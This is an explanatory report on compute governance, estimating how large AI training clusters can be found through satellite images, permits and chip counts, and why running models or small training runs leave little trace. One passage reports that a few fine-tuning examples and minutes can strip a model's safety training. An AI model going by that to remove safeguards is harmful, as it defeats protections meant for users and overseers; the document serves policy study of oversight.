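# How large AI training clusters can be traced, and why a running model is harder to detect

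## What compute governance is and what the traceability argument claims

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to observe, steer or restrict the development of artificial intelligence. Governments practise it when they limit exports of advanced chips, buy computer time for university researchers, or require companies to report very large computing jobs. Much of the case for this approach rests on the fact that training an advanced model is harder to hide than running one. Developers train the most capable AI models in installations with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and installations of that size are hard to hide. The finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can run on a small fraction of that equipment, and a server running it looks from outside like any other server.

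### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and even a small language model has several billion of them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer runs examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to improve later attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, the main phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Further rounds, which need less computing, then adapt the model to its intended uses.

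Inference is running the finished model. A user submits a question, and the chips compute an answer from the question and the model's weights, which don't change. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell only the answers, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights the public can download. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) publishes for Congress, calls this an "open model".

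"Compute", short for computing power, can mean either the chips that perform calculations or the number of calculations they perform. That number is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s means operations per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the safety report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would need about 3,200 years at its peak rate to perform that many operations.

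AI chips are processors built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They perform many calculations at once. A cluster is a set of these chips networked to work on one task. The chips usually sit in one data centre, because sending data between distant sites slows the work, but a cluster can span several.

### What governments want from compute

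*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, distinguishes three uses of compute in policy. Visibility means knowing who develops and runs advanced AI. A know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud companies to establish who is renting their chips, supports this. Allocation means shifting computing power between projects or countries by subsidizing access or denying it. Enforcement means getting people to follow the rules, for instance by cutting off a customer who breaks them or, more speculatively, by building limits into the chips. Traceability bears most directly on visibility, but the other two also depend on it, because a regulator cannot cut off access to chips it does not know about.

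Heim and colleagues warn that governments could use the same powers to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and they recommend leaving small-scale and consumer computing alone.

### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of why compute suits these purposes. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. The paper gives four reasons.

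Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips, housed in a building with enough power and cooling to run them. For example, Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that by one estimate would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Data centres of this class can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners have to obtain permits and secure a power supply.

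Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip decides who may use it and can end a user's access by disconnecting the machine. A chip also has a finite capacity, so two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time.

Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count the chips in a cluster, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and rate of communication with neighbouring chips. These figures let the inspector work out what the cluster can train.

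Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Because there are so few suppliers to monitor, chips are easier to trace and to withhold.

Some of these properties matter more than others to the argument about traces. Being able to count chips helps an inspector who is already on site, but it does not help find an undeclared cluster. Excludability and concentration mainly provide control, which benefits whoever has it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that when a resource is this easy to meter and withhold, private or state enclosure becomes the default and sharing the exception.

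Sastry and colleagues then rated the other inputs to AI, and the trained model, on the same four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

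The ratings are the authors' judgement, not measurements. Data, algorithms and weights are information, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, and the copies survive if the original is deleted. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled people are easier to notice than files, but their ability is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to track or direct them. Few organisations can produce a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and a company that guards its weights can refuse access to them, which is presumably why the trained model's excludability is rated "medium". The company loses that control if the weights are leaked or publicly released.

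### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute governance with the control of nuclear material. Uranium ore becomes yellowcake, and enrichment turns yellowcake into reactor fuel or, at higher levels, into material for a bomb. Similarly, raw materials become chips, and training on those chips produces a model of lesser or greater capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, with stages that an outsider can monitor. They note that the match is not exact, because chips are the equipment rather than the material being processed. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, while the material passing through is data.

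The comparison is attractive because nuclear controls exist and have worked fairly well. States keep accounts of nuclear material from the mine onwards, put serial numbers on items, and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Compute even has one advantage, because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59.

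The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect in several ways, most of which the paper itself identifies. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards and inspectors have no equivalent of the radiation detectors on which much nuclear verification depends. Enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has very many, so a large cluster is weak evidence of its owner's intentions. Nuclear governance also took decades to build, mostly in response to crises.

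The most important flaw in the nuclear analogy here is that model weights can be copied for free. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to obtain one, because the builder still needs fissile material. But a person who downloads a model's weights gets the product of the training run without needing the cluster.

### The argument in three parts

The traceability argument is easier to test when its claims stand separately:

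- (a) Making a frontier model requires a very large installation.
- (b) Such installations leave traces that outsiders can find.
- (c) A finished model can run in places where no trace distinguishes it from other computing.

Any of the three could be false while the others hold. Sastry and colleagues used (c) as a reason to care about (a) and (b). They argued that regulators cannot reliably find every copy of a model, and that thieves or hostile states may run copies the developer never released. Some harms also don't depend on how widely a model is used, since a single copy could cause harm by designing a dangerous pathogen. Rules on use therefore need support from rules on development, and compute is the easiest part of development to observe. On this reasoning, regulators need to discover a training run before the weights spread.

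Many years of evidence support **part (a)**. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years before the 2024 paper. The leading companies still act as though more compute produces better models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. However, this spending shows how much compute the leaders choose to use, not the minimum that would suffice.

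Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance depends on three conditions: a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They conceded that progress in algorithms, chips and decentralised training was slowly weakening all three. Any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach each year, but they argued that the best models at any moment will still come from the few developers with the largest clusters, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. This supports the traceability argument for frontier models, but not for dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, which more and more people will be able to reach. Some specialised models already take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP.

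A newer objection comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which argues that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training: letting a model reason for longer or try many times, giving it software tools, and compressing it to fit consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. If so, the size of the training cluster is a poorer guide to danger than it was. But long reasoning and repeated attempts also need chips, and Ansari estimates that in some cases they use close to the compute of a small training run. Part of this shift therefore moves the physical footprint from training to inference rather than removing it.

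**Part (b)** comes in stronger and weaker versions. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) wrote that the chips for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". The longer paper, which all three co-wrote, acknowledges that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, although nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. It also notes that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so finding the building does not show what runs inside. Similarly, Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the false-alarm rate.

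Evidence for (b) can locate an installation, identify the work being done there, or both. Locating an installation is much more common. The term "outsiders" also covers anyone from a hobbyist with commercial satellite pictures to a regulator who can demand a cloud company's billing records.

**Part (c)** rests on how little hardware is needed to run one copy of a model. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips per copy, and judged such copies extremely difficult to detect. Smaller models need less hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that small models often do better on tests than in real use.

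The paper that lists the four properties adds an important qualification to (c). Deploying a model widely takes a large amount of compute in total. Running models already used more compute than training them when the paper was written; Amazon's cloud division estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work. A company that serves millions of users from its own servers therefore needs data centres as conspicuous as those in (b). But the compute used for wide deployment need not all belong to one owner. Once the weights are public, a million people can each run a copy at home, and their combined computing power may be enormous without forming a cluster that anyone could find.

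So (c) holds for a single copy but is wrong for a large centralised service. The cases in between are harder to judge, such as a state or criminal group secretly running thousands of copies. Whether such a group escapes notice depends on how many chips it needs and how small a cluster an investigator can find.

### Which evidence bears on which part

Calculating how many operations and how much memory a model needs helps test (a) and (c), because it gives the size of the installation in each case. The most direct test of (a) is to try training a model across scattered or smaller clusters. If that succeeded, it would also weaken (b), because there would no longer be a single large site for observers to look for.

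Satellite images, building permits, electricity and water records, chip counts and company accounts all bear on (b). Most of this evidence concerns companies that made no effort to hide. Smuggling prosecutions help correct for this because they involve people who did try to hide, though only those who were caught. Measurements of power draw and network traffic at a data centre help show whether an observer can tell training from inference, which is the boundary between (b) and (c). Heim and colleagues expected the two to differ somewhat, because a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

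Laws and treaty proposals set the size of purchase, training run or cluster at which duties begin. These thresholds can be compared with what investigators have managed to find, although the laws and proposals cannot show that detection works.

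## What a training run needs and what a running model needs

A few lines of arithmetic give the size of installation that training or running a model requires. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the chips multiply each weight by an incoming number and add the product to a running total, so each weight costs about 2 FLOP. Training must also work out how much each weight contributed to the model's errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total comes to about 6 FLOP per weight per token:

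training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" here means the number of weights. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. For these models, the formula includes only the weights in use, called the active parameters. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with the ones before it.

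Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens would take about 5×10^26 FLOP. Those inputs are illustrative, but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Such estimates vary in quality. When a developer publishes too little to calculate from, Epoch AI infers the training compute from how well the model performs.

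### The size of a training cluster

The number of chips depends on how fast each one works and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

A chip's peak speed is the manufacturer's rated maximum. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 5×10^26 FLOP needs about 145,000 H100s to finish in that time.

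Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the IT power of an H100 at 1,453 watts, including the chip's share of its server and network. The cluster of 145,000 chips therefore draws about 210 megawatts, or 250 to 295 megawatts with cooling and other overheads. It costs about $8 billion to build and equip, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for large AI data centres. The owner can use that equipment for years, so one run accounts for only part of the price. At $1.95 an hour per H100, roughly what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, using the 145,000 chips for 100 days would cost about $680 million.

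These figures depend on the hardware. According to Epoch AI, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak speed. A GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 using 8-bit numbers, and draws 2,090 watts. If utilisation stayed at 40%, the same 5×10^26 FLOP would need only 29,000 of these GPUs, drawing 60 megawatts and costing about $2.3 billion.

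Developers have used such gains to train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept to that trend for a year after Grok 4, a 2026 run would take about 2.5×10^27 FLOP. On the newer GPUs with 8-bit numbers, that run would again need about 145,000 chips, which would now draw 300 megawatts and cost $11.5 billion. This is an extrapolation, since Grok 4 remains the largest run with a published estimate. But it shows how frontier runs can stay as conspicuous as before while a given amount of training compute becomes easier to hide.

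A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Over 300 days, the example run needs 48,000 H100s and 70 megawatts, a third of the original figures. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Competing companies can't extend their runs indefinitely, because a rival who starts later will have better chips and algorithms. A developer whose priority is to stay hidden may accept that disadvantage.

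Existing sites are larger than a single run requires. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and could complete the example run in about three weeks. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could train more than 20 models a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to train over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A developer could therefore train a model on the scale of 2023's frontier models using a small share of a publicly known data centre's capacity.

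Models somewhat behind the frontier can take far less compute to train. A mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would have broadly the proportions of the largest open-weight models. The formula gives 7.2×10^24 FLOP for its training, less than 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. About 2,100 H100s could train it in 100 days, drawing 3 megawatts, and renting them would cost about $10 million. The final training run would fit in a fairly ordinary data centre, so part (a) of the traceability argument, that making a frontier model requires a very large installation, does not extend to a model like this one.

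### What one copy of a model needs

Running a model requires only the forward calculation, so the 6 in the training formula becomes a 2. The other requirement is memory:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

The memory formula counts all the parameters, including the inactive ones, because any of them may be used for the next token. Developers can save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the model and the text it is processing.

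That server draws about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. By Epoch AI's cost figures it would be worth about $300,000, and renting eight H100s at the 2024 price would cost about $16 an hour.

| Task | Chips | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 5×10^26 FLOP, H100s, 16-bit | 145,000 | 210 MW | $8 billion |
| Same run, GB200 servers, 8-bit | 29,000 | 60 MW | $2.3 billion |
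| Run of 2.5×10^27 FLOP, GB200 servers, 8-bit | 145,000 | 300 MW | $11.5 billion |
| Training the trillion-parameter model, H100s, 16-bit | 2,100 | 3 MW | $115 million |
| Running one copy of that model, H100s | 8 | 0.012 MW | $0.3 million (server only) |

All the training rows assume 100 days at 40% utilisation. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 18,000 in chips. Advocates of compute governance usually have this contrast in mind, but it compares two different models. For the trillion-parameter model alone, the factor is about 260. The sizes of the best closed models are mostly secret, but even one with five trillion parameters would fit on about five of these servers at 4 bits, which is consistent with Sastry and colleagues' estimate of a few dozen chips per copy.

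A server that can run the trillion-parameter model could not realistically train it. Training would take its eight chips about 70 years at 40% utilisation. It would also need more memory than the chips have, because training stores the weights at higher precision, along with a record of how each one is changing. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s.

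Training and inference also differ in how much the chips must communicate. When groups of chips train a model together, they repeatedly combine their proposed changes to the weights. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every exchange involves two terabytes of data. A running copy only has to receive questions and send answers. The trillion-parameter model needs 8×10^10 FLOP per token, and chips generate text inefficiently because they spend most of the time fetching weights from memory. If the server achieves 10% of its peak speed, it produces about 10,000 tokens a second for all its users combined. That is roughly 40 kilobytes of text a second, about the data rate of a music stream.

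*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference for enforcement. In its example, an inspector would let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but restrict their connection to the outside, so that text could get through but training data could not. The same difference also makes running models easier to hide, because copies of a model don't need to communicate with one another, and an owner can put each in a different building with an ordinary internet connection.

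Smaller models can run at home. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits, and fewer in practice. Models that fit on such a card are therefore much smaller than the trillion-parameter example. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that what such a card can run trails the best models by 6 to 12 months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how programs such as Ollama and LM Studio easily run quantized models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies cannot monitor them. The website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. When the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, small versions for local use were also available, with instructions for running them. People anywhere can download a model, whereas a 2024 count cited by Gomes found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries.

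Changing a model can be cheap too. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes discusses, Qi and colleagues used ten training examples and less than $0.20 to undo the safety training of an OpenAI model. They did it through OpenAI's service, so the price doesn't show what the same change would cost on a home computer. But the UK's AI Security Institute has found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards. Someone who has the weights can therefore change how the model behaves without using enough compute for anyone to notice.

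### When running a model takes a large fleet

Part (c) of the traceability argument, that a finished model can run without a distinctive trace, does not hold for services with millions of users. The formulas help show when running a model becomes as large an operation as training one.

The largest consumer services are far past that point. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed several years of its computing capacity in terms of power. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to inference for about a billion users. That suggests it used some 870,000 H100-equivalents for serving, six times as many as the example training run uses. The power required would be about one watt per user.

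At the same ratio, a service with 100,000 users would need about 90 H100-equivalents, which fit in a dozen servers. The ratio comes from a company whose users mostly ask short questions. Heavier use would need more hardware, but even ten times as much would be a small installation.

AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, need more computing power. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, one server with the trillion-parameter model can run 200 of them. Ten thousand agents would then need 50 servers, or 400 chips, drawing 0.6 megawatts. Agents also have to reread long records of their own work, which take up memory. If that raised the requirement tenfold, ten thousand agents would need 4,000 chips and 6 megawatts. A million agents would need between 40,000 and 400,000 chips, which is the range of frontier training clusters.

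An organisation could therefore run thousands of agents without a very large data centre, and the number it can run on the same hardware is rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its AI compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Inference depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, so FLOP/s alone understates what newer hardware can do. Models are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That range is too wide for a forecast, but even at the low end, a small hidden fleet becomes much more useful every year.

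Using a lot of computation on each answer can also fill a data centre, but only if it is done often. If a developer has the model attempt a hard problem 1,000 times and write a million tokens on each attempt, one server would take about 28 hours to produce the billion tokens. A laboratory could do this unnoticed for a few important questions, but a company that answered 10,000 such questions a day would need about 93,000 H100s, drawing 135 megawatts.

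The distinction between training and inference is even less clear in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The developer has the model attempt many problems, which is inference, then scores the attempts and adjusts the weights so that successful ones become more likely. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But generation runs at much lower utilisation. If utilisation is 10% for generation and 40% for learning, generation takes 57% of the chip time, and more if the developer discards some attempts before the learning step.

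A large reinforcement-learning run still needs many chips, but much of the work resembles running a model for customers. The chips that generate attempts need new weights only from time to time, so they can be further apart than the chips in the earlier stage of training. This makes a single, tightly connected cluster less necessary.

### How companies divide their compute

The leading developers use the same fleets for research, training and serving. The published figures come from company documents and press reports, and most describe 2025.

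Epoch AI reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, which includes training, and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. It puts OpenAI's total cloud bills for those years at $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion. By these figures, the share for research and development fell from about three quarters to just over half.

Epoch AI has compiled similar figures for three other companies. Two are Chinese: MiniMax and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI.

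| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' numbers come from the documents they published when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Anthropic's are less certain. The news site The Information reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, and Epoch AI assumed that the remaining 60% of revenue went to inference. All four companies spent a much smaller share on inference than the 90% that Amazon's cloud division estimated for machine learning in general, presumably because few of Amazon's customers develop frontier models.

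At about $2 an hour per H100, Anthropic's inference spending would have paid for roughly 154,000 H100s running all year, slightly more than the example training cluster. At the same price, MiniMax's inference spending would have paid for about 2,900 and Z.ai's for about 1,000. The Chinese companies may have paid quite different prices, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that a company can offer a commercial AI service to the public with too little hardware to stand out.

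Research as a whole takes more compute than a final training run. MiniMax's budget would pay for about 11,000 H100s running continuously, and Z.ai's for about 21,000. Both are several times what the final run for the trillion-parameter model requires, and experiments probably explain much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it pays for a long run.

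A company that develops new methods has to maintain a large fleet of chips for years, which gives observers more to find than a single run of 100 days. But the size of the final run is a weaker guide to the model's abilities than it used to be. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more. Transformer notes that testers did not find Grok 4, which was trained on a record amount of data, markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A group that copies published methods can also skip many of the experiments and do without much of the hardware that would have exposed it.

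Total spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Epoch AI puts the company's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. An amended prospectus disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. No company could hide purchases on this scale from its suppliers or investors, whether it uses the chips for training or for serving.

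It is much harder to see what Anthropic is doing with its chips at any given moment. The company schedules training around the hours of peak demand, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Forlini describes software that the company uses to distribute its work across several cloud providers and four families of chips. So a chip may serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night. Finding a fleet like this shows that its owner could carry out a large training run, but not that one is under way.

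A large number of AI chips does not imply a frontier developer, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to cloud customers, advertising systems, smaller AI companies and others. Some of that capacity could support a frontier-scale training run if its owners chose.

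### What remains of the contrast

These calculations extend part (c) from single copies to small fleets. A few thousand chips can run thousands of agents or a modest public service while drawing less than 10 megawatts, and inference produces no distinctive sign that outsiders could use to detect such a fleet. They can detect only the number of chips in one place or under one owner. The purpose of the work matters mainly because frontier training needs many chips, while running a model may need very few.

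The same reasoning exposes a weakness in part (a). If a few thousand chips are too few to notice, then the 2,100 that could train the trillion-parameter model in 100 days are too few as well. Small-scale training is about as hard to trace as small-scale inference. Training is much easier to trace than inference only when the training run is at or near the frontier.

An authority that wants to control how people use a model has to account for small fleets as well as large ones. One approach that Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor that data centre closely. The authority would then supervise one large installation instead of searching for many small ones. This approach has to begin before anyone steals the weights, and it cannot help with open-weight models.

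## What satellite images and building permits reveal

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the owner of the example cluster of 145,000 H100s would have to release about 210 megawatts of heat outdoors, day and night. The cooling equipment is large enough to count in satellite images. Epoch AI has used this to build a public database of 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

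### How researchers find a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers usually first learn of new data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Often they know only the town or county, so they search satellite images of the area. For example, after The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they scanned Madison County in Google Earth and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they noticed while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre nearby in New Albany, Ohio.

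The researchers use free, frequent images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to date the clearing of land and the completion of a roof. Each pixel in these images covers ten metres, so to count the fans on a cooling unit they need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

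Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above, so Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

- **Cooling equipment.** This usually consists of rectangular units with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** Most run on diesel. They look like a row of identical boxes along the side of the building.
- **A substation.** This is where high-voltage power from the grid comes in. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China a plain building often covers it and only the cables are visible.

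Building permits supply much of the information missing from satellite images. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Many owners install enough generators to run the whole site, so the total gives a second estimate of the site's power. But the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than that, which makes the estimate too low. Gas turbines also need an air permit. Applications often include blueprints, an address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, so they can describe a site before it is built.

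Other filings help date construction. A Texas filing gave 24 December 2025 as the expected completion date for the data halls in the second building of Stargate Abilene, a campus that OpenAI uses. Satellite images from mid-January were consistent with that date, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

Only some local governments publish permits online, and the rules differ even more between countries. An owner can also spread a project over several jurisdictions, so searching the permits of just one can miss part of it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI powered its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

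### From fans to chips

The next step is to turn the equipment in the picture into an estimate of computing power. Epoch AI took the specifications of several hundred cooling products and measured how their capacity varies with visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. The resulting model estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

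total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

Two more formulas lead from power to computing capacity:

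number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of each chip ÷ peak speed of an H100

To estimate a site's computing capacity, the analyst must know the type of chip, which a picture of the roof can't show. Sometimes the company has disclosed it. Otherwise, Epoch AI assumes that the site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. The estimate therefore depends on sales data (the subject of "Counting chips and following the money") as well as on pictures.

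The cooling model can be checked against a permit document for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their combined capacity is 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. The permit document lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so this flow is equivalent to 212 megawatts, which differs from the model's estimate by less than 1%.

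This agreement supports estimating cooling capacity from the photograph, but not estimating the computers' power from cooling capacity. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would give the building 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts per building, so someone who relied on the towers alone would have overestimated the computers' power by a factor of more than two. Some of the gap may be spare cooling that owners install for hot days, breakdowns or hotter chips later.

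The same site shows how much the type of chip matters. Epoch AI estimates that the first building, which opened in 2024, has about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which probably opened in mid-2026, has the same 79 megawatts of power but about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because it holds newer Google chips.

Stargate Abilene offers more evidence than most sites. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the campus, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total facility power, some from direct reports and others from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI judged 147 megawatts the most trustworthy.

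The chip count gives nearly the same power estimate. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Crusoe disclosed that each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. At 2,090 watts each, the figure for a GPU in a GB200 server, they would draw about 105 megawatts, or 146 megawatts for the whole building at a peak PUE of 1.4. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. Epoch AI uses the same 103 megawatts for each building's IT power. Crusoe had reported that figure earlier, so the agreement is partly between two companies in the same project and doesn't independently test the satellite images. The full campus is equivalent to about a million H100s.

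### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. Where the group had a reference figure, such as a known number of chips, the cooling model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it. But the group had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so its errors may be larger at new sites. In principle, the cooling capacity could be half or twice the prediction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

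The worst known error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was far too high for a building of that size. A similar mistake that inflated an estimate by 50% might have gone unnoticed.

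Epoch AI's main measuring method, counting cooling fans, does not currently work on one of the standard data centre designs of Amazon, the world's largest cloud company. These buildings have no obvious fans on the outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Estimates also change as evidence comes in. One version of the database lists the IT power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 as 1,246 megawatts, and another lists it as 946 megawatts. The 300-megawatt difference is larger than the entire example training cluster.

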